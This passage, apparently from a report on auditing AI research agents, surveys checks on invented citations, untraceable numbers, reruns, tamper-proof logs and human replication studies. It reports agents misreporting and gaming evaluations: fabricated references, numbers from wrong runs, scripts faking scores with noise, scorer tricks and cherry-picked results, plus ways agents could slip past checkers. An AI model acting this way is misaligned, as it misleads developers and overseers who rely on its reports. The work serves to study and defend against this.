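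An audit of PubMed Central that Topaz led for *The Lancet* gives a far lower rate. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said there were about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from the same archive have about 51 references each, so their 0.27% is nearly 1,400 references per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times as many. The *Lancet* audit counted only references it flagged as fabricated, while the excess measured by Zhao and colleagues would include anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Both audits found a steep rise, but the true level in biomedicine is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

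These are mostly papers that people submitted. How often models invent references depends heavily on whether they work from memory. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of the references they were asked for, and got every field right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, which is the right response for a model that can't look anything up, but it invented 21% of the answers it did give.

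*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports much better results. Queen and Zou reused the prompts from a 2023 study in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Newer models explain some of the difference, but the task may also explain some of it. The 2023 prompts asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can cite whichever famous papers it has memorized well, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular missing reference.

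Search helps when the software retrieves real papers and uses code to verify each citation. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from dedicated academic search tools that work this way and found almost none invented. Giving a model a search engine and leaving it to write the reference is a weaker safeguard. Xu and colleagues found that search made no consistent difference across their 13 models. Written rules did not stop the coding agents in Zhang and colleagues' study from citing fake references.

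### What arXiv and the conferences do

ICLR (2025) required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the output. For the 2026 conference, ICLR checked every submission's references automatically. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of papers, checked the flags, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people saw each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be invented, and authors could appeal.

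ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, ran its check later, after it had accepted its 2026 papers, and the consequences were harsher. An automated check of the final versions, followed by human review, found citations to non-existent work in over 100 papers. ACL rejected all of them, and they had to go through the normal resubmission process.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output, such as invented references. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors must afterwards submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before the restrictions end. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Earlier evidence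 supports their doubt. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators, who were not specifically auditing references at the time. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the invented references survived into the versions that journals published.

A ban deters people because they have careers to protect. An AI developer can't count on a ban to deter the agents it uses for its own research, but it can copy the detection step and refuse any paper whose references don't resolve. However, an agent that keeps revising until every reference passes could replace an invented paper with a real one on the same topic, whether or not it supports the claim.

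### Whether the source supports the sentence

Zhao and colleagues think that real papers cited for claims they don't make are already more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. Tay found that this problem remained after the search tools had nearly eliminated invented references.

To check support, a program must work out which claim a reference is meant to back, obtain the text, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) automated these steps to help peer reviewers in software engineering. Identifying the claims was easy. Obtaining the text was harder, since the tool found free copies of only 57.6% of the references. It located the right evidence 98% of the time when searching an abstract but 68% when searching a whole paper. If the 68% rate held for the references it could obtain, it would find the relevant passage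 for about 39% of all references (0.576 × 0.68), and it would still have to judge whether the passage supported the claim.

The abstract is often not enough to check a citation, because abstracts tend to give the main result and leave out its limits. Some automated graders require even less than an abstract. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, instructs its judge model to count a reference as supporting a claim if only the title is available and it suggests that the paper is relevant.

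A checker needs only one clear passage to show that a paper supports a claim. To show that it doesn't, the checker has to rule out every passage in the paper, including those in the appendices.

Suppose an agent writes, "Frontier models do not sabotage alignment research", and cites *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues. A title search finds the paper, and the citation gives the correct authors and year.

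The sentence is still too strong. An accurate version is "Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four 2025 models in simulated research tasks." The agent's version extends this result to all frontier models and all alignment research, and presents a failure to find sabotage as a finding that there is none.

*Understanding before verifying* (2026) offers a scale for such judgements. It separates cases where the source is unrelated to the claim, is related but doesn't address it, is misreported, contradicts the claim, partially supports it, or is accurately reported. Only the first four count as major errors. The agent's sentence has some basis in the source but overstates its scope and strength, so it counts as partially supported and not as a major error. Yet a developer who believed the sentence might stop monitoring its research agents for sabotage, while a citation to an unrelated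 paper might do no harm if the claim happened to be true. A checker for alignment research would need to weigh how much depends on the sentence as well as how far it departs from the source.

### What each check costs

The papers in Xu and colleagues' audit average 39 references, and their program raised about one flag per 22 papers. At that rate, 10,000 new papers would produce about 450 flags, which one person working at the original team's pace could check in just under three months. AI-written papers would probably produce more flags. Checking the details of each reference adds very little work, because the program already has the database record and can correct most errors by copying it.

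Checking whether the sources cited in the same 10,000 papers support the claims made about them means comparing at least 390,000 citations with their sources. If each took a person ten minutes, which is optimistic for a source they haven't read, the work would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work for one person. Models could do much of the reading, but people would still have to review the results until someone had shown how often the models miss an overstatement like the one about sabotage.

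Once a program has verified that a paper exists, it can store the result and reuse it whenever another agent cites the same paper, so as agents write more, the number of lookups grows more slowly than the number of references. But a checker must judge separately whether the paper supports each new sentence that cites it.

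## Tracing reported numbers and running the code again

A program can check a citation against databases that the agent did not help create, but the evidence for a reported number, if any exists, is usually in the agent's own project files.

The invented paper described earlier reports that a training method cut a model's deception rate to 15%. A checker can search the project's files for that figure, check whether it came from the run the paper describes, and rerun the code to see whether it produces the same figure.

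### Searching the files for the number

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried the search on papers from *Into the Unknown*, whose organisers had released the agents' working files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. The files supported 158 of the results but not the other 53. A simple search for a matching value accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another.

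Research projects contain so many numbers that almost any value will match something. A reported 15%, for example, matches every stored value from 0.145 to 0.155, which might include a training setting, a timing or a score from an unrelated test. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported results slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere in the files.

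Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. After weighting to represent all the numbers in these papers, the share is 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as the error itself. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. One figure of 1.57, reported as computing overhead, appeared only in a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

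That match looks like a coincidence, and such coincidences make the split between misattributed and missing numbers less clear. If 88% of deliberately wrong values match something, an invented number will usually match something too, and the annotators would then have counted it as belonging elsewhere. The agents also may not have invented all six numbers with no match. Some came from earlier papers, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing without saving them. The four-in-five figure is good evidence that a search misses most unsupported numbers, but weaker evidence that agents rarely make numbers up.

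### Matching a number to the right run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The checker first extracts the paper's numbers, skipping whole numbers without a percent sign and anything with only one significant digit. It keeps the surrounding 160 characters of text with each number or, for a table cell, the row label, column header and caption. It then collects every number in the project's result files, along with its label and file name. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because writing a number in a note doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

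For each reported number, the checker finds the stored values that round to it and scores how well their labels fit the paper's wording:

score = words in common ÷ √(distinct words in both together × words in the paper's context)

Suppose the text around the 15% contains eight meaningful words, and the stored result's label and file name contain six, four of which also appear in the text. That makes ten distinct words, so the score is 4 ÷ √(10 × 8), or 0.45, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12. A training setting that happened to be 0.15 might share no words with the text and score zero.

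One real paper reported an entropy of 0.8749. The checker matched it to a stored value labelled as half-chain entropy in bits, with a score of 0.38, and certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

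A wrong number can still score well by luck if a project contains hundreds of similar results with similar labels, because it may match one of them. The checker therefore repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the number changed. For a claim of 15%, the decoys are the other odd percentages from 5% to 25%. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

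Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, the annotators judged 78 traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, which makes the result more credible, but both annotators were members of the team. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, always towards the number belonging elsewhere. The true precision may therefore be a little lower.

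The word score and the decoys guard against different errors. The word score alone raised precision on the hand-labelled numbers from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys did not raise it further. But the decoys cut the share of deliberately wrong values that were certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they would matter most with an agent that invented numbers.

The checker is probably weakest when an agent confuses two closely related runs, for example by attributing one model's 15% to another. The stored result's label might be right except for the model's name, so it would share three words with the sentence instead of four. It would then score 3 ÷ √(11 × 8), or 0.32, well above the threshold, and the decoys might match nothing. In the tests, the checker certified 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest preventing such errors by having software copy results from the files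 into the paper instead of having the agent retype them.

### Numbers the checker cannot certify

The checker certifies only 23% of reported results, so most of the results it doesn't certify are sound. In the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, 100 typical results would divide roughly as follows.

| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
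| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |

Treating "not verified" as "false" would wrongly reject 44 traceable results, 57% of those uncertified, to catch the other 33. In the papers used for development, 72% of the uncertified results were traceable.

The checker can miss a sound result when one sentence reports five numbers, because many of the words have nothing to do with any one number and lower the score. It can also miss a result in a dense grid, where the decoys may match as well as the real value, or when a log line with a vague label outranks the correct entry.

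A language model can recover many of the traceable results that the checker misses. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage from the paper and the checker's three best matches. The model recognised 97% of the traceable results in a test set of 129, compared with 54% for the checker. But across all the labelled results, it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, nearly three times as many as the checker. When both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52. It is sensible to let the checker certify what it can, use the model to sort the rest, and have people check whatever remains doubtful.

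### Comparing agents and judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 papers. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker seemed to find the same proportion of the traceable numbers whichever agent had written the paper.

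That can't be the whole explanation. If 92% of the checker's certifications are right, it must find at least 70% of an agent's traceable numbers to certify 76% of all that agent's numbers. That is about twice the share it finds on average, so some of OpenAI's advantage must come from files with clearer labels. The evidence that the checker treats agents equally came from a sample deliberately weighted towards certified numbers, which would tend to hide differences in the share of traceable numbers it finds for each agent. The GPT-6 Astra figure is also based on only four papers.

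Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the benchmark's own judge, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that an agent can pass the judge by getting its headline figures right, because the judging includes only about two or three questions per paper on whether numbers trace to the records. This remains a hypothesis because a manual reading of 14 uncertified numbers found some traceable and others that appeared in no file.

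The choice of judge affects the results too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the original instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Each judge gave very similar grades when it graded the same paper again, so the difference is not noise. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the variation between developers was small enough to be due to chance.

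Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the fewest failures and the open-weight models the most. That ranking is more reliable than the original integrity check's count of 21 passing papers out of 135. Nobody has established which judge's verdicts are closer to a human expert's.

### Faults that a correct number can hide

A number can come from the right run and still mislead, for instance if the agent ran 20 variants and reported only the best. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how well a checker finds such faults with and without the records behind a paper. It studied two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2.

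Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth position. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which rows would be accepted, and the researchers varied the task to bring out four faults.

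- Choosing easy benchmarks. The systems could pick from 20 datasets of increasing difficulty with meaningless names. When the list included the best previous score on each, the AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list.
- Using test data in training. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But both sometimes used part of the dataset or generated their own without disclosing it in the paper, and the AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs.
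- Choosing a flattering metric. The systems had two equally valid metrics, and label noise lowered one more than the other. Neither system showed a pattern of picking the flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which metric the instructions mentioned first.
- Selecting results by test score. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five experiments, then reversed their test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores. Once that experiment had the best test score, it picked it 49% of the time.

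Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

Even with the logs and code, it flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of its flags would be correct. The 74% may also be optimistic, because Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults themselves and edited the logs to match, while a real agent might leave no such trace. A newer model would probably read the same files better.

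### Running the code again

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FabScore*, combined file inspection and re-execution in one automated audit. A coding agent carries out four stages.

1. It extracts the numerical results and figure labels from the paper and treats each as a separate claim.
2. It reads the code and any stored logs, looking for contradictions or enough evidence to confirm the claim.
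3. It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that are still unsettled.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 144 papers with code. The papers came from three automated research systems and a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, and they contained 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a run supports the claim | 50.0% |
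| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the one the code produced | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent cannot settle the claim | 28.8% for the two verdicts together |

The three fabrication verdicts together account for 21.2% of claims. If several apply to a claim, FabScore uses the one for the earliest stage of the experiment, so a wrong dataset takes precedence over a wrong result. The labels are broader than the usual meaning of fabrication, because a wrongly coded formula counts as experiment fabrication and a number from the wrong run can count as result fabrication. The most common kind of experiment fabrication was code that used simulated or fixed values in place of part of the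 experiment, at 45%.

Fabrication rates differed widely between sources. Chen and colleagues found fabrication in 0.4% of claims from FARS, the newest system, and in over half of those from MLR-Agent, a simpler system from 2025. At the conference, 59% of the accepted papers they checked and 81% of the rejected ones contained at least one fabrication. The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on the mix of sources, so it isn't a general rate for AI-written research.

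Six researchers reviewed the claims that FabScore had flagged in 30 papers. When FabScore ran with Claude Code, they confirmed 142 of 144 flagged claims, a precision of 98.6%. With Codex, precision was lower, at 80.1%, but FabScore flagged more claims, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of 337.

Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, but on the same papers Codex found almost twice as many confirmed faults as Claude Code, so Claude Code may have missed around half of the faults or more. This estimate is rough because the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. Since Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full audit, the true share of false claims is probably higher than 21.2%.

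Most of the false results could be detected without running any code. Among the 206 claims labelled as result fabrication, 85.9% contradicted logs or other files already in the project, and 10.2% contradicted the results of a new run. In one FARS paper, the agent reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file recorded 2.2. These proportions partly reflect the order of the stages, since FabScore doesn't rerun an experiment if the logs are enough to judge the claim. They still suggest that a developer with limited computing power should read the stored files first.

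The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the false claims that FabScore later detected, and 10.2% of those involving experiment fabrication. When their reviews did address a false claim, they mostly pointed to contradictions within the paper. Only 4% of those reviews mentioned a mismatch with the code.

### Matches and mismatches

In *ScientistOne* (2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google audited 75 papers from five research systems, including their own system of the same name. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud regions. Meng and colleagues reran the submitted code using each problem's standard scoring program and compared the score with the one in the paper. They also had a panel of language-model judges compare the paper's description of its method with the code.

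| System | Score matched on rerun | Paper described the submitted method |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Rerunning the code tests a reported number but can miss a false description of the method that produced it. DeepScientist's reported scores nearly always matched the rerun scores, yet two-thirds of its papers described a method that the code did not use. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun score but described an algorithm that the agent had never written.

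A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. Five AutoResearchClaw programs crashed on the rerun because they depended on helper files that were missing. Two AI Scientist v2 programs scored worse because a setting on the original machine had turned on extra tuning. Other mismatches were real reporting errors. In four of its seven failures, the AI Scientist v2 had taken its score from a different experiment, usually one with a better result. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher figure appeared in the project's files, so a simple search for it would not have caught the error.

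Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne to avoid such errors. When it writes a sentence containing a number, it attaches the line of the experiment log that the number came from, and a program compares the two. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched to within 5%. All five systems used the same underlying model, so the software around a model can make its reports more reliable. ScientistOne did have an advantage, because Meng and colleagues also designed the audit. One ScientistOne paper still described a search guided by a language model when the code made no calls to one.

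*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) has a stricter standard for a successful rerun. The system checks a paper's claims against the literature, the derivations and the code, and runs the code when it can. A run counts as evidence only if its dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. If a run fails, the agent may repair file paths or software versions, up to three times, but may not change the experiment. Without that rule, an agent could keep editing the experiment until it got the reported number.

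FactReview was tested on 300 papers, most of them written by people. It wrongly accepted 6.8% of the claims that annotators had marked as flawed or questionable, compared with 15.3% for Codex with the same instructions. Little of this difference came from running code. Only 28 of the papers had code, and for those, switching off execution raised the rate of wrong acceptances from 6.5% to 8.0%. At least one experiment ran to completion for half of the 28, but only eight had a run that tested a claim under the right conditions. The most common obstacle was missing data or model files.

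### Random variation, missing seeds and cost

Many experiments give slightly different results each time they are run. A program's random numbers depend on a starting value called the seed, and a new seed can change how a model trains. A checker therefore has to decide how large a difference to allow between the reported result and the rerun.

Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times and allowed a difference of 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. This works well when the results barely vary. But if the invented paper's deception rate had a true average of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the rule would accept anything from 6% to 54%, including the reported 15%.

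Rerunning the code with the original seed would not help either. Twenty runs with new seeds would expose the lucky result. Their average would probably fall within about 4 points of 30%, but they would take twenty times as much compute as one run. When a paper gives no information about variation, Yue and colleagues allow FactReview to mark a mismatched result as questionable instead of wrong.

The seed often isn't available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, examined what the developers of 24 research systems had released. It found code for 83% of the systems, but seeds or execution traces for only 38%. Without an execution trace, which is a step-by-step record of a run, a checker may have plausible code but no way to tell whether the agent ever ran it. The survey did not test whether the released code worked, so outsiders could rerun at most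 83% of the systems from public files.

A developer checking its own agents can save every seed and trace, but it still has to pay for the reruns. Yue and colleagues spent an average of $14.40 on each paper with a completed experiment. They kept the cost low by limiting each paper to an hour and one GPU, and by training models only when a central claim needed it and the budget allowed. If the 15% came from a training run that used eight GPUs for two days, repeating it would take 384 GPU-hours.

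It takes less compute to load the saved model and repeat only the deception test. This would confirm the measurement, but it wouldn't show that the paper's training method produced that model.

### Who writes the logs

Most of these checks rely on files that the agent could have written itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker ignores the agent's notes but accepts its result files, and an agent can write "deception rate: 0.15" into a result file as easily as into a paper. The program behind the Kimi Code paper described earlier added random noise to fixed scores, and a program like that can save its output in an ordinary, properly labeled results file.

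Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a better record. Their log keeps every entry, including rejected experiments, and a correction is added as a new entry. Each claim in a paper has its own entry, linked to the result that supports it and to the verdict of whoever checked it. The log identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. If an agent reported an improvement of 4.2 percentage points and the linked result showed less, a reviewer could find the contradiction with one query. Yin and colleagues have not tested the design on real agents.

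*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) suggests judging such records partly by whether a person can check a claim faster than they could redo the work. A log with a million entries and no links to the paper would fail that test.

An agent can still make false entries in a better format, so the recording has to happen outside its control. The computing cluster could save every job's code, data fingerprint, seed, start and finish times and output where the agent can read them but not change them. If the agent reported 15% without running the experiment, the record would contain no matching job. The agent also couldn't change the output afterwards, or pass off one model's score as another's without contradicting the record. The record would include any runs the agent left out of its paper, which makes this the most practical defence against selective reporting.

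Ding and colleagues point out that such a log misses steps taken outside the monitored software, and that nothing forces anyone to compare the finished paper with the log. To close these gaps, the agent would have to be unable to run experiments anywhere else, and the comparison would have to be automatic. The log would also record the output of a program that printed 0.15 without training a model. A running time of two seconds might reveal this, since training takes longer, but someone would have to check.

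### Flawed experiments that reproduce perfectly

One conference paper in Chen and colleagues' audit reported a success rate of 85.5%, give or take 4.5. The evaluation script started from a fixed rate of 85% and added random noise. Rerunning it would give roughly the published figure, with realistic scatter, but FabScore found the fault by reading the code.

Reading the code is less reliable when the fault is subtle. One task in Meng and colleagues' audit was to arrange a table's columns so that a language model could process it more efficiently. DeepScientist's program scrambled the columns in a way the scoring program didn't detect, and rerunning it reproduced the reported score of 0.697. Only two of the five language-model judges flagged the code, too few to count as a violation. Meng and colleagues found the same trick in programs by two other systems, one of them ScientistOne.

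The scoring bug described earlier, which counts blank answers as truthful, would cause the same problem. Every rerun would give 15%, and a tamper-proof log would record 15%. To find the bug, someone would have to read the model's answers or measure its deception with a test that the agent did not write.

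## Replication and fraud detection in human science

Replication can expose flaws that re-execution would repeat. Human scientists have been replicating experiments on a large scale for more than a decade, and in the fields where they have done this most, about half of published findings, or fewer, replicate.

### The large replication projects

In the best-known project, published in 2015, a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. They used the conventional standard for statistical significance, that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. The effects were about half as large in the replications.

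The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, showed how hard it can be even to attempt a replication. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. A replication took 197 weeks on average from choosing the paper to publishing the result, and each experiment cost about $53,000.

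None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking questions. For 68% of the experiments, the team could not get the original data even on request, and for 32% the original authors gave no help or never replied. Most of the experiments that did start needed changes to the agreed protocol. In one, the mice did not develop the tumours that the next step required. A team that can't get an experiment to work hasn't tested the claim, so the unfinished experiments are weak evidence about whether the original findings were true.

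*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for positive results, the median effect in the completed replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. Of the positive results scored on five measures of success, 40% passed at least three.

The most recent large project is SCORE, a programme on the social and behavioural sciences funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports its replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Most of the replications had samples large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the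 original size, so small samples explain few of the failures.

The replication success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Thirteen different measures gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The measure that gave the highest rate pooled the new data with the old, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. The definition would also matter for the invented paper on deception. If its method cut deceptive answers from 30% to 15% in the paper but from 30% to 25% in a replication, the claim would pass a test of whether deception fell but fail a test of whether it fell by as much as the paper reported. The replicator needs to choose the test before seeing the result.

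SCORE also measured two weaker kinds of repeatability, summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Researchers who repeated the original analysis on the original data got precisely the published result for 54% of 143 papers. The rate was 77% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Separately, for each of 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the data in whatever way they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but came very close to the original effect size only 34% of the time. Across the programme, the different measures of credibility were only weakly related. So if an agent's code gives the same number twice, a developer can't assume from this that the result is likely to replicate.

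### How honest tests produce false findings

Ordinary statistics can produce failure rates like these without any fraud. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis explained how in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

Suppose researchers test 1,100 ideas, 100 true and 1,000 false. The prior odds that an idea is true, R, are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. If power, the chance that a study detects a true effect, is 0.8, then 80 of the true ideas give positive results. If the false-positive rate, α, is 0.05, then 50 of the false ideas also give positive results. Of the 130 positive findings, 80 are true, or about 62%.

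Dividing these counts by the 1,000 false ideas gives the general formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive findings that are true. It is the same quantity as a checker's precision, with an experiment in place of the checker:

PPV = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + α) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 62%

An agent might instead try 20 independent variants of each idea and report the best. A false idea would then come up negative in all 20 tests only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so α rises to about 0.64. Power rises to nearly 1, because 20 tests would almost never all miss a true effect. The PPV falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.64), or about 14%.

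Variants that share the same data are not independent, so 20 of them would do less damage than this. But agents can search very widely. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%. If α were that high in real research, with R still at 0.1 and power at 1, only 9% to 16% of positive findings would be true. However, the prompt practically invited a search, and a neutral prompt might lead to fewer false findings.

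Replication repairs much of this damage if the replicator tests only the variant that the agent reported. In the example with 20 variants, 100 true ideas and about 640 false ones test positive. A new test with a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05 would leave 80 true ideas and 32 false ones, raising the PPV to 71%. A second would leave 64 true ideas and fewer than two false ones, for a PPV of about 98%. But this arithmetic applies only to findings that arose by chance. If the agent's scoring script has a bug and the replicator makes the same mistake, the false finding will replicate every time.

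### Tests that need only the paper

Because replication is slow, people who look for errors and fraud in published research often start by checking the arithmetic. In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced a simple way to check whether a reported average is possible.

Suppose 25 people rate a model's honesty in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings can average 3.47. Percentages can be checked the same way. A deception rate of 15% is possible on a test with 40 questions (six deceptive answers) but not on one with 30, where four deceptive answers would be 13% and five would be 17%.

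Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in about half of the 71 psychology papers they could test. Many of these errors have innocent causes, such as a typing mistake or a participant who skipped a question. The test also works only on small samples, because with 100 or more whole-number ratings, every average with two decimal places is possible. AI benchmarks often have far more than 100 questions.

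Statcheck, a program by Michèle Nuijten and colleagues, looks for a different inconsistency. Papers usually report a test statistic with a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Statcheck recomputes the p-value from the statistic and the sample size and compares it with the reported one. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.03, statcheck will find that the p-value should be about 0.07, which is not significant. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016), Nuijten and colleagues found an inconsistent p-value in about half of the papers they checked. In roughly one paper in eight, an error may have changed the conclusion.

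A capable generator could pass both tests without trying to. If it invents individual scores and calculates the averages and p-values with ordinary code, the arithmetic will be right. It could also run both tests on its own draft and fix whatever they flag. The tests are still worth running because they take almost no effort and can catch a careless agent that copied the wrong sample size or statistic. But a pass is very weak evidence that an experiment took place.

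Looking at the underlying data reveals much more, at least when people fabricated it. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. His report, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), separates the trials by whether he had individual patient data.

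| | Trials | Trials he judged to contain false data |
|---|---|---|
| With a spreadsheet of individual patients | 153 | 67 (44%) |
| With only the summary in the manuscript | 373 | 6 (2%) |

The gap between the two groups partly reflects which trials Carlisle examined closely, because the journal asked for spreadsheets when a trial looked suspicious, and later from all trials from certain countries. Even so, a spreadsheet can reveal what a summary hides, such as a block of rows that someone has copied and pasted to create extra patients.

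An AI agent wouldn't need to copy and paste, because it can write a short program that draws thousands of different patients or model answers from a realistic distribution. The Kimi Code paper used a crude version of this method, adding random noise to fixed benchmark scores. Reviewers with access to raw data would therefore probably catch fewer fabrications by a capable agent than Carlisle caught in the trials he examined, unless a record outside the agent's control shows where the data came from.

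### Preregistration and registered reports

To discourage selective reporting, researchers can preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before collecting data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so researchers don't have to hunt for a positive result to get published.

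Errington, Denis and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary articles. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), looked at large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, 2 of 25 did. Other practices also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

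A research plan constrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They reported that 58 of the trials had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, even though the journals officially endorsed rules against this.

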